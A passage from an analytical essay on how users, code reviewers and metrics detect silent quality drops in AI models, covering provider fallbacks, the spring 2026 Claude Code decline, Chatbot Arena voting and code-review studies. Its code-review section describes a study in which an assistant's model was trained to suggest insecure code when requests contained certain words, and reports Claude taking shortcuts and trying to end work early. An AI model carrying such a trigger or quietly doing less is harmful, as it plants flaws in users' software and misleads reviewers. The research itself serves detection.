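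Published test scores can hide fallbacks too. Anthropic ran some tests on Fable 5 with its safeguards active, so Opus 4.8 handled any task that a classifier flagged. It ran others only on Mythos 5. The table compares three coding tests. In SWE-bench Pro, the model repairs real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, it carries out tasks on a computer's command line, and in ProgramBench, it rebuilds programs from their compiled form.

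| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| ProgramBench | 84–93% | not reported | 79–88% |

On SWE-bench Pro, the safeguards made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a classifier, and Opus 4.8 completed them. That is more than four times the average rate Anthropic reported for user sessions. Anthropic did not report a separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5 because its cyber classifiers block that kind of task. People whose daily work resembles one of these tests therefore can't learn much from the average rate about how often fallback will affect them.

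The Terminal-Bench scores leave a small puzzle. If Fable 5 had matched Mythos 5's average on the trials it finished and Opus 4.8 had matched its own average on the rest, the combined score would have been:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or the mid-task handover may have hurt performance. With a few hundred trials, the gap could also be due to chance.

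For several other tests, including the academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic's summary gives a score for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. A customer who uses those scores to judge Fable 5 has to assume that no classifier will intervene.

### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex requests

A few months earlier, OpenAI had sent requests to a weaker model without telling all of the affected users. When it introduced the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that security professionals and other developers "may be impacted" by new safeguards. *Cyber Safety*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, explains that under these safeguards, classifiers looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent risky requests to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in that field.

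When OpenAI wrote that page, only the latest test version of the Codex command-line program displayed a notice of the switch. The company promised to add notices to all its other Codex products within days. Until the notices arrived, users of those products had to check their request logs for the name of the model that had answered. OpenAI also acknowledged that the classifiers might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

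One user did so after Codex suddenly became slower and felt different. *Ask HN* (2026), the user's post on the forum Hacker News, includes a log entry from February 12 that lists GPT-5.2 as the answering model, with the status "completed" and no error. This is a single user's account, but it fits the mechanism that OpenAI described.

OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic". At first, OpenAI could restrict whole accounts, but it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases. A flagged developer could lose GPT-5.3-Codex even for unrelated work, so here too the rerouting could affect much of one person's traffic while affecting little traffic overall. Flagged users could report mistakes through a feedback command or verify their identity to get the model back.

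Unlike Anthropic with its hidden limit, OpenAI described its fallback in public documentation, left the true model name in the logs, and treated the missing notices as unfinished work. The fallback was still a silent quality drop for a developer who used one of the other Codex products and never opened a log.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, prohibits the companies it covers from making misleading statements about compliance, according to a Fortune (2026) article about the same Codex model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI rejected that reading of its framework, and the dispute concerned those safeguards, not the rerouting. Banning misleading statements is different from requiring a company to tell a user that it has weakened a particular answer.

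## What user complaints and impressions detect

Users complained about most of the faults described so far before a provider explained them. Complaints can therefore reveal silent quality drops, but they can also miss a real drop or raise a false alarm, and the provider may take weeks to believe them.

Nobody can calculate what share of quality drops user complaints detect, because that would require a complete list of drops, and the public record contains only those that a provider confirmed, often in response to complaints. Claude Code's decline in the spring of 2026 is still a useful case, because users published their evidence and Anthropic later published its own account.

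### How users noticed the Claude Code decline

Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-April many developers and heavy users were saying Claude increasingly ignored instructions, took inappropriate shortcuts and made more mistakes in complex work. Ten days later, Fortune (2026) reported that several power users had canceled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

Of the three changes behind the decline, the lower effort setting lasted longest. Anthropic took 34 days to restore the old setting, although it had lowered it on purpose and so did not need to search for the cause. The bug that kept deleting the model's reasoning lasted 15 days, even though users described its effects fairly precisely. The length limits lasted four days, and Anthropic mentions no particular complaint that pointed to them.

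Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in its evaluations or through its employees' own use of the product. Symptoms also varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

Many users noticed no decline. In *Issue*, a long Hacker News discussion that began on April 6, several heavy users said they had seen none. Some of them split their work into small, tightly specified tasks. One, whose team reviews every step, suggested that the team's separate research and planning stages made up for the thinking others found missing. The majority who stayed on medium effort may have preferred the shorter waits or may not have noticed a difference.

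Other users noticed a change but blamed themselves. One commenter assumed that his expectations had risen or that he was giving Claude poor context. Another thought Claude kept proposing to stop for the day because he had told it his deadline. People who explain a drop this way don't report it, so the provider hears about it later.

### The session logs from AMD

On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public GitHub page, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. In the complaint, quoted by TechRadar, she wrote that the tool "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks" and that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

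Her post included a statistical report, also published separately as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 analyzed logs from the engineer Ben Vanik and wrote the text. The logs cover January 30 to April 1 and include 6,852 session files from four software projects, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. A tool call is a single action by the model, such as opening or editing a file.

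The main measure is the number of files Claude read for each edit it made. A programmer who changes a function without looking at the code that uses it is likely to break something, and the same is true of a model. The report divides the logs into three periods:

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
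| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Bursts of visible self-correction per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

Most of the drop in Claude's file reading came more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. Claude read 5.2 files per edit in the week of February 9 and 2.8 the next week.

Vanik's report also uses the length of the encoded signature on each block of reasoning to estimate how much the model was thinking. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still readable, signature length closely tracked text length (a correlation of 0.971). By this estimate, the typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month, and was about 600 after March 12. Between March 5 and March 12, Claude Code also stopped showing users the reasoning text, which the report concludes hid the decline from them.

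The figures have several weaknesses. The first period contains only about 1,160 edits, judging from the 72 edits to unread files that made up 6.2% of the total. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits for March 8–23. Vanik's work had also changed. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project. In early March, he moved to five, ten or more at a time across ten projects, and his requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. A commenter on Hacker News suggested another explanation, that the code might have become too tangled for any model to work on well after Vanik's agents merged 191,000 lines in a weekend.

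Vanik wrote a script that searched Claude's messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and stopped it from ending its work early. The script fired 173 times between March 8 and March 25 and never before. This is one of the most widely repeated figures and one of the weakest. Vanik had added each phrase after a specific incident, so the script was tuned to the behavior of the period in which it fired. The count is also inconsistent within the report, where the breakdown by type of phrase adds up to 149 and the daily chart adds up to 176.

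The table is better evidence than the script, because a user's anger may make him interrupt more often but doesn't affect whether Claude opens a file before editing it. The logs are good evidence that Claude was working differently for Vanik in March than in early February. They are much weaker evidence of how much of that difference came from the change in his own workload.

### Anthropic's replies and its later account

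Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on April 6 that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, not how much the model thought. He added that Claude, reading logs without the reasoning text, might have mistaken missing text for missing thought. This objection does not apply to the decline in February, when the logs still contained all of the reasoning text.

Cherny offered a different explanation for February. Opus 4.6 had used "adaptive thinking" since its launch on February 9, which meant the model set how long to think on each turn instead of working to a fixed budget. He also pointed to the lower default effort and told users how to raise it. But Vanik wrote in the same thread that he saw shallow reasoning even at maximum effort with adaptive thinking off. If he had used those settings throughout, neither change would explain his logs, but he did not say when he had chosen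 them.

A few hours later, after reading five transcripts from another user, Cherny (posting as bcherny) confirmed that the user's sessions had run at high effort on every request, so the default effort setting was not the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was probably giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested switching it off. One commenter said this made a huge difference, but the user who had sent the transcripts tried it and still got poor results.

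Anthropic's full account, published on April 23, confirmed Laurenzo's main complaint. Claude Code had become worse, and two of the three changes had reduced the reasoning available to the model. But those changes explain only part of Vanik's data. The lower default would have affected his sessions from March 4 at the earliest, and only if he kept it. The deletion bug overlapped with the last week of his logs, and the length limits came two weeks after the logs ended.

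Anthropic's account does not explain the February decline, since it begins with the March 4 change and does not discuss adaptive thinking. It also does not explain complaints about Opus 4.6 in other companies' products. A Hacker News commenter had seen the same hasty fixes through Copilot. In *Is Opus 4.6 broken?*, Peter_Jaeger described buggy code and half-finished plans in the coding tool Cursor, where the default effort was high, according to a forum reply. Anthropic said its API was unaffected, so these complaints may have been false alarms. They could also have had the cause that Cherny suspected in the five transcripts.

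The report's most serious suggestion is that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reports the company's denial that the changes were related to limited computing power, and according to Techzine, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team repeated its earlier assurance about peak loads. Vanik's own data provide little support for the theory. Estimated reasoning was low at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time, when many Americans are online, but after March 8 it was about 18% lower outside working hours than during them. The highest hourly value is based on only 13 blocks.

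### Harsher votes on unchanged models

One participant in the Hacker News discussion searched his own logs and found that his swearing per message had doubled in a week. "Either the model has degraded, or my patience has," he wrote. He could not tell which from his logs, because he and the product might both have changed.

To tell whether a model has become worse or its users have become pickier, researchers need people's judgments, over time, of a model that stays the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such judgments in Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the vote.

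The researchers used votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept only pairs in which both models had a fixed version. Each model was either a dated release that a company promises not to alter or one whose weights anyone can download. They excluded 23 names that could refer to a changing model. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs.

They then measured how the share of "both are bad" votes changed over time within each pair. They ignored differences between pairs, since one pair may simply contain better models. Across all pairs, the share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, from an average level of 17.1%. It rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

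Voters had not become worse at telling good answers from bad ones. When they chose between two answers, they picked the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, and that share did not change in 2024. Chen and colleagues describe a voter as rejecting both answers when even the better one falls below her threshold for an acceptable answer. She may reject more answers because her threshold has risen or because she reads more closely and finds more faults in the same answer. Neither changes which answer she prefers, and the two causes cannot be distinguished from the votes alone.

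The rise could also have had causes outside the voters' heads, and the researchers tested four of them:

| Rival explanation | What the researchers compared | Rise in "both are bad", points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | All votes, adjusted for language, code, math and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Harder prompts | Easy, one-question prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Changes in how the models ran | Dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases only | 1.41 |
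| Changes in how the models ran | Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the voting page | Trends between one redesign and the next | 1.03 to 2.61 |
| A different crowd of voters | The same voter over time | 1.90 |
| A different crowd of voters | The same voter on the same pair | 2.30 |

People who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. Their chance of rejecting the same pair rose by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They must have brought the higher standard with them, perhaps from using better models elsewhere. But voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience.

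A change in the prompts is the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because the data contain no text. People may have asked more demanding questions in ways that the seven tags do not capture. A fixed model's information about current events also goes out of date, and none of the tags identifies questions about recent news. The rise was similar (1.61 points) among prompts that recur often, but there were too few votes to rule out no rise at all. The site also identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.

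When users' standards rise, they can reject noticeably more of a model's answers even if the model hasn't changed. A team that rejects 17 of every 100 answers would reject about 27 of every 100 six months later if its standards rose at the pace of Chatbot Arena's voters. An average Chatbot Arena model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was nearly the same in both months, at 19.4% and 20.6%.

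The models in this study are long out of date, but the study measures how people judge answers, and people still compare today's answers with the best they have seen. The pace at which their standards rose can't be applied unchanged to programmers in 2026, because it comes from volunteers who enjoy comparing models, in a period when much better ones kept arriving.

The rate of 1.71 points a month gives a rough scale for the Claude Code case. At that rate, rejections would rise by about 2.6 points in six weeks, whereas Vanik's interruptions rose more than sixfold between early February and mid-March. The two measures are different, but a slow rise in standards could hardly explain a change that large, and it could not explain why Claude read fewer files.

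### GPT-4 and the prime numbers in 2023

A real change in a model can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. In one test, they asked the model whether a number, such as 17,077, was prime (divisible only by itself and 1) and told it to reason step by step. The March version got most of the numbers right, but the June version classified most of the primes as not prime.

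Critics argued that GPT-4's apparent decline in mathematics reflected a change in how it answered, not a loss of ability. "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" contains evidence for their view, since the average answer shrank from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June. The March version wrote out its working as instructed, while the June version's answers were little longer than a yes or no. A model that always answers "composite" would score 0% on a list of primes and 100% on a list of composites, and neither score would measure its skill at arithmetic.

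Showing that the June version had lost the ability would have required getting it to write out the steps and seeing it still fail. A developer whose software sent the March prompt in June would have received worse answers whether or not the ability was lost. The comparison showed that GPT-4 had changed in some way and that the change could hurt users, but it did not establish that the model had become less capable.

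### When complaints carry information

A complaint is more useful when it describes a symptom that not every bad answer shares. "Claude feels dumber" could equally result from a lower effort setting, a harder task or the user's bad mood. A report that Claude forgets the reasons for its own edits after a long break points to a small part of the software. Anthropic credited its fixes to people who had used its feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Cherny's five transcripts helped narrow down a cause more than most of the surrounding thread did, because he could look up the effort setting and the amount of reasoning on each turn.

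Complaints are also better evidence of a real decline when they share a start date, because rising standards have no particular beginning. In the Hacker News thread, people dated the decline to the past two or three weeks, to about a month earlier, to the launch of Opus 4.6, and to the arrival of the one-million-token context window. Three overlapping changes would produce this scatter, but so would random bad luck. Dates also become less useful once a complaint is famous, because readers start to reinterpret their own recent failures. Several commenters said the thread had convinced them that they had not been imagining things. A complaint from early March, before the decline was widely discussed, is therefore stronger evidence than one from mid-April.

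Logs help because the software records them before anyone becomes suspicious. Vanik could look back to January 30 only because he had kept his. According to him, Claude Code deletes session records after 20 days by default, so a user who became suspicious in late March would already have lost everything from February. Users still need to compare logs from similar kinds of work, and his logs are weakest on this point.

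Comparing against something fixed can account for changes in both the user and the work. In a study by Chen and colleagues, 17 of 18 unchanged models with enough votes appeared to be getting worse, with an average decline of 1.40 points a month across the group. When the researchers subtracted the trend they had measured on other unchanged models, the average decline fell to 0.19. A team could similarly keep a set of old answers and grade them again alongside new ones. If the old answers also get lower grades than before, the grading standard has changed.

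People can easily get the comparison wrong, though, and a precise number makes the mistake more persuasive. In April 2026, the company behind the coding benchmark BridgeBench announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from second to tenth place in its test for made-up answers. BeInCrypto gives the scores as 83.3% and 68.3%, and quotes the company's claim that this proved Anthropic had weakened the model. VentureBeat reported that Paul Calcraft, an outside software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. Each task in the first run was therefore worth almost 17 points. On the six tasks that both runs shared, Calcraft found a drop from 87.6% to 85.4%, and most of the larger swing appeared to come from one invented answer.

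## What code reviewers can see

Code reviewers have an advantage over most users because they can run an answer as well as read it. Professional code usually goes through several checks. It is compiled or loaded, run against supplied tests, and read by a colleague and perhaps an AI reviewer, and then customers use it in production. Each check exposes some kinds of quality loss better than others.

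| Loss | Check most likely to expose it | How it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Compiling or loading the code | It rarely does |
| Wrong result on ordinary input | Supplied tests | No test covers that part of the code |
| Missed edge case | A test written for that case, or close reading | The supplied tests use only typical input |
| Weak security | A review that looks for security problems | The code works for every honest user |
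| Slow algorithm | A test with a lot of data, or production | The test data are small |
| Poor design | Reading by someone who knows the project | The code gives the right results |

### Two functions that pass the same tests

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that merges overlapping date ranges, so that a company's leave calendar shows March 1–9 as one entry instead of March 1–5 and March 4–9 as two. At its real ability, the model writes this Python function:

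```python
def merge_ranges(ranges):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(ranges):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
    return merged
```

The function sorts the ranges by start date and goes through them in order. If a range starts on or before the last day of the latest merged range, the function extends that merged range. Otherwise it begins a new one.

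The weaker function is the same except that it loops over `ranges` instead of `sorted(ranges)`. It works as long as the ranges arrive in date order. But if March 10–12 comes first and March 1–5 second, the second range starts before March 12, so the function treats the two as overlapping. It keeps the later end date, ignores the earlier start date, and returns only March 10–12, dropping five days of leave without raising an error.

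Both functions compile. The supplied tests cover two overlapping ranges, two separate ranges, and a short range inside a long one. The test writer listed the dates in order, as people tend to, and both functions pass.

Supplied tests often have gaps like this. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real bug reports, each with tests for checking a model's fix. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines 14,446 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) that had passed those tests. When other researchers applied stronger tests, 2,682 of the patches (18.6%) failed.

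A colleague who reads the weaker function may notice that comparing each range with the latest merged one works only if the input is sorted. The function is still correct if the leave database always returns ranges in date order, so she has to find out where the ranges come from.

The reviewer can expose the fault by adding a test. If she passes in March 10–12 followed by March 1–5, she gets back one range instead of two. The test takes a minute, but she has to think of unsorted input first.

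With a reference answer, the reviewer can compare the two functions and see that they differ only in the word `sorted`, so she knows what to test. She could also run both on random lists and look for different results, even without knowing which results are correct. The weaker function loses the earliest start date whenever the earliest range isn't first in the list. In random lists of five ranges with different start dates, this happens 80% of the time, so the functions disagree at least that often. The reference answer also gives her a reason to think the model could have done better, which the failed test does not.

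A slow algorithm would pass all of these checks. A third function could compare every range with every other and always return the right answer, but for 100,000 ranges it would make about 5 billion comparisons, while sorting takes fewer than 2 million. On a test with three ranges, both methods finish instantly. The function that loses leave days is the fastest of the three because it skips the sorting.

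### What human reviewers notice

No published experiment appears to have secretly lowered a coding assistant's general quality and counted how many developers noticed. The nearest evidence concerns insecure suggestions and comes from much older assistants. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked 30 professional developers from three companies to write code that encrypted social security numbers, queried a student database, and looked up internet addresses.

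Ten developers had no AI tool, ten had a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had a tool that wrote whole snippets on request. The researchers had trained the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code when a request contained certain words. The table compares the snippet group with the group that had no tool. An injection flaw lets an attacker run commands by putting them in a program's input.

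| Security flaw | Snippet tool: accepted the planted flaw | Snippet tool: insecure final code | No tool: insecure final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 90% | 100% | 44% |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 80% | 11% |
| Injection into a database query | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Injection into a system command | 70% | 70% | 20% |

If rejecting the planted code counts as noticing the flaw, the snippet group's detection rate was between 10% and 30%. That may be an overestimate, since the one developer who rejected the planted key wrote another insecure one. All ten developers accepted at least one planted flaw, including the four who worked in cybersecurity. Their code passed the functional tests, so its ordinary behavior didn't reveal the flaws. The database task is weaker evidence about the tool, because developers without a tool did just as badly.

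Unrelated errors could distract even people with security expertise. One security specialist using the completion tool had chosen a secure encryption mode, but while fixing an unrelated error, he accepted a suggestion that switched to the weak mode. He also accepted a suggested key because he believed the tool would "sort me out with a key of the perfect length".

An earlier study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Today's assistants write much better code, but these studies also measured how carefully people check a suggestion that works. Better assistants may give people less practice at finding faults.

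The developers in these experiments were writing code, and a reviewer who only has to read it might do better. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 participants, most of them professional developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. Every version contained one of two security flaws and an ordinary bug that affected only a rare case, much like the unsorted dates. The researchers did not mention security at first.

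Only 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found the ordinary bug. Of the 80 whose version had a textbook database injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 had a version that wrongly accepted negative numbers, and only 14 of them (21%) noticed. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again. Another 13 found the injection flaw and 7 found the missing number check, but 60 participants never found the vulnerability in their version. Nobody found the ordinary bug on the second reading. All participants reviewed faulty code, so the study does not provide a false-alarm rate.

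People also find more when they know what to look for. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 150 participants in which asking reviewers to focus on security made them an estimated eight times as likely to find the vulnerability in the code. A security checklist brought no significant further gain. Reviewers of silently degraded code get no such instruction. Even if they hear a rumor that the assistant has become worse, they know less about what to look for than reviewers who are warned of a vulnerability in the file.

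### What AI reviewers catch

Many teams now have a second model review each change. Shen and colleagues tested this on 90 AI-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the supplied tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mostly based on stronger tests. Three Claude models, which could read the project and run their own tests, reviewed every patch at three levels of reasoning effort. Each cell below gives the percentage of wrong patches flagged as wrong, then the percentage of correct patches flagged as wrong.

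| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% / 6% | 53% / 6% | 55% / 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% / 6% | 40% / 9% | 51% / 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% / 6% | 36% / 20% | 49% / 11% |

Even the best setting missed 45% of the wrong patches. The stronger tests suggest that about 17% of incoming Django patches are wrong. At that rate, review by Opus at medium effort raises the share of accepted patches that are correct from 83% to 91%.

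The reviewing model's quality can also drop silently. If someone lowered Opus from medium to low effort without telling the team, it would miss 11 more of the 55 wrong patches without raising additional false alarms. The team would see only that more code was passing review. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any reasoning before its verdict, and six of those were wrong.

The true hit rates may be higher, because some of the "wrong" patches may have been acceptable. The stronger tests are based on the project's official fixes and can check for more than the bug report specified. In the calendar example, a patch might fail for not merging March 1–5 with March 6–9, which touch but do not overlap. According to a model's classification of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report clearly required the tested behavior in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32. Without those 32, too few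 patches remain to confirm the benefit of higher effort. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses this kind of review, though the result does little to promote it.

An AI reviewer also can't find a violation of a rule it doesn't know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted errors that broke business conventions, such as the proper way to divide an insurance premium. AI reviewers caught between none and all of the errors, depending on how far they could infer the rule from the code. One function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points. In all five reviews, the model flagged an assumption about sorting and declared the function correct.

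A reviewer like that might well spot the unsorted dates but miss a mistake that only someone who knows what the dates mean can see. The `<=` in the function is right for employee leave, because an employee who is on leave until March 5 and again from March 5 has one continuous absence. The same `<=` is wrong for hotel bookings, because a guest who leaves on March 5 does not overlap with one who arrives that day.

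AI reviewers did much better against deliberate attacks. In *CyberDual* (October 2026), Yang, Lee and colleagues tested three of them on 1,088 changes to open-source libraries, each with a planted, working security flaw. The reviewers had to repair the code, and the researchers then checked whether the flaw could still be exploited. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the attacks, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 88%, and Codex with GPT-6-Sol 91%. Only 28 attacks got past all three. The researchers did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes.

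In many failed reviews, the reviewer had not read all the changes. When the reviewers had to check a long history of 50 to 199 changes, Sonnet 5 had displayed none of the planted lines in 38% of the cases it missed, compared with 36% for GPT-6-Sol and 11% for Opus 4.8. In every successful review of this kind that the researchers could trace, the reviewer had seen at least one planted line. Sonnet 5 also caught 90% of a set of 143 attacks when it saw only the relevant changes, but 80% of the same set when it saw the full history.

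Reviewers caught more attacks when they ran the code. In one of the three set-ups, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of attacks when it only read the code and 94% when it also built or ran it. Sonnet 5 had written no test input of its own in 60% of its misses, compared with 27% of its catches. Running the project's existing tests did not help, and reviewers had done so more often in the reviews that failed. Yang and colleagues caution that a reviewer who already suspects a piece of code is more likely to test it, so the testing may not have caused the catches. The calendar example suggests that testing can lead to a catch, though, because a list in the wrong order exposes a fault that the three supplied tests miss.

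These hit rates of 85–91% are weak evidence of how well reviewers would catch mediocre work. The researchers prompted the reviewers to look for one class of security flaw, and each attack contained a specific defect that they could confirm by running it. A silent quality drop may leave a team with clumsier functions, weaker error handling and a few more missed edge cases. Often no single line is wrong, and no program can prove that the model would normally have done better. The hit rates never exceeded 55% on the Django patches, which were ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes should be easier to find in one respect, because nobody has hidden them. The two studies used different models and definitions of a miss, so the gap between their hit rates is only suggestive.

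### What shows up in production

The weaker calendar function could run for months without trouble if the leave database returns ranges in date order. If someone then connects a second calendar that returns them out of order, entries start to disappear. An employee complains and a developer adds the missing `sorted`, but nobody is likely to ask whether the model was degraded when it wrote the function.

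Until faults like this surface, a team has to rely on impressions and statistics. Developers' impressions can be wrong even about speed, which they could check against a clock. In early 2025, METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools on each of 246 real tasks in projects the developers knew well.

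The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment with newer tools, in which AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for ten returning developers and 4% for 47 new ones. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect. METR also called the data unreliable, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30–50% of those surveyed had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thought the real speedup was probably larger but still warned against trusting developers' own estimates.

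Neither experiment tested whether developers notice worse answers, and comparing this week's answers with last week's is different from estimating AI's overall effect. But the developers in the 2025 experiment mistook a 19% slowdown for a speedup of similar size, and a few more faulty functions a week would probably be harder to notice.

Company statistics avoid this problem if they measure the right thing. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can review) that each engineer merged into the shared code. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

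Human reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold in number while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Results from other projects are less uniform. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a human with AI help closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organizations, found that the review rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points below the 80% rate for other pull requests. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses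 AI than with how colleagues treat the code.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the usual warning signs hardly changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change than to open a new feature.

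A modest quality drop would be hard to detect in the revert rate. The company averaged about 7,000 pull requests a month over the whole period. If 2% of them were reverts, that would be 140 a month, and chance alone would typically move that number by about √140 ≈ 12. If worse answers led to 10% more reverts, there would be 14 extra a month, barely more than the usual fluctuation. The difference would become clear over a year if nothing else changed, but this company tripled its output and handed much of its reviewing to AI.

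Most faults also never lead to a revert. A developer who finds the calendar bug will fix it by adding one word in a new pull request, leaving the original change in place. A slow or clumsy function that works may stay for years. When output rises quickly, the revert rate also misses some faults that will later lead to reverts, because new pull requests enter the total before anyone finds their problems. He and colleagues take their figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that such measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

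Poor design is the hardest loss to see in such figures, because it affects whoever has to change the code later. Researchers can measure this effect directly by having other developers extend the code. *Echoes of AI* (2025) did this in a controlled experiment and found no reliable evidence that code written with AI help was harder to develop further. The experiment compared code written with and without AI, so it does not show what would happen if the AI became worse.

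Counts of bugs and incidents come closer to what users experience. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a literature review, cites data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers showing that by May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. These are a vendor's figures reported second-hand, and they conflict with the more reassuring results from the single company. Even if the rise is real, hurried reviews or developers using AI for unfamiliar work could have caused it without any model getting worse.

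## What reviewers of client work can see

Reports, legal drafts, financial analyses and consulting advice have no equivalent of a software test suite. A developer can test a function by running it on an awkward list of dates, but a manager has to check a market forecast by reading it. Some faults are much easier to find by reading than others.

### Two market-size memos

Suppose a software company is thinking of building a scheduling product for dental clinics, and will go ahead only if the market is worth at least $40 million a year. Its consultant asks a model for a memo on the size of the market. The model multiplies the number of clinics by the share likely to buy and the yearly price:

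40,000 × 25% × $6,000 = $60 million

When the model works at its real ability, it also includes a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the result changes when an assumption changes. Sales of similar products suggest that 10% to 30% of clinics would buy, so the market could be worth between $24 million and $72 million. It would be worth less than $40 million if fewer than one in six clinics bought. The model therefore advises the company to test demand before spending any money.

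The degraded memo has the same layout, chart and sources, and its arithmetic is correct. It leaves out the range, gives $60 million as the answer, and advises the company to go ahead.

The client can redo the multiplication and look up the number of clinics, and both will be right. She will notice that the range is missing only if she expected one. A partner who has read a hundred such memos probably would, and so would anyone who could compare it with the other memo. But a rule that every memo needs a sensitivity analysis would also flag memos where the omission is harmless. If the company needed a market of only $20 million, the whole range would be above that, and leaving it out would not change the decision.

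### What a reader can look up

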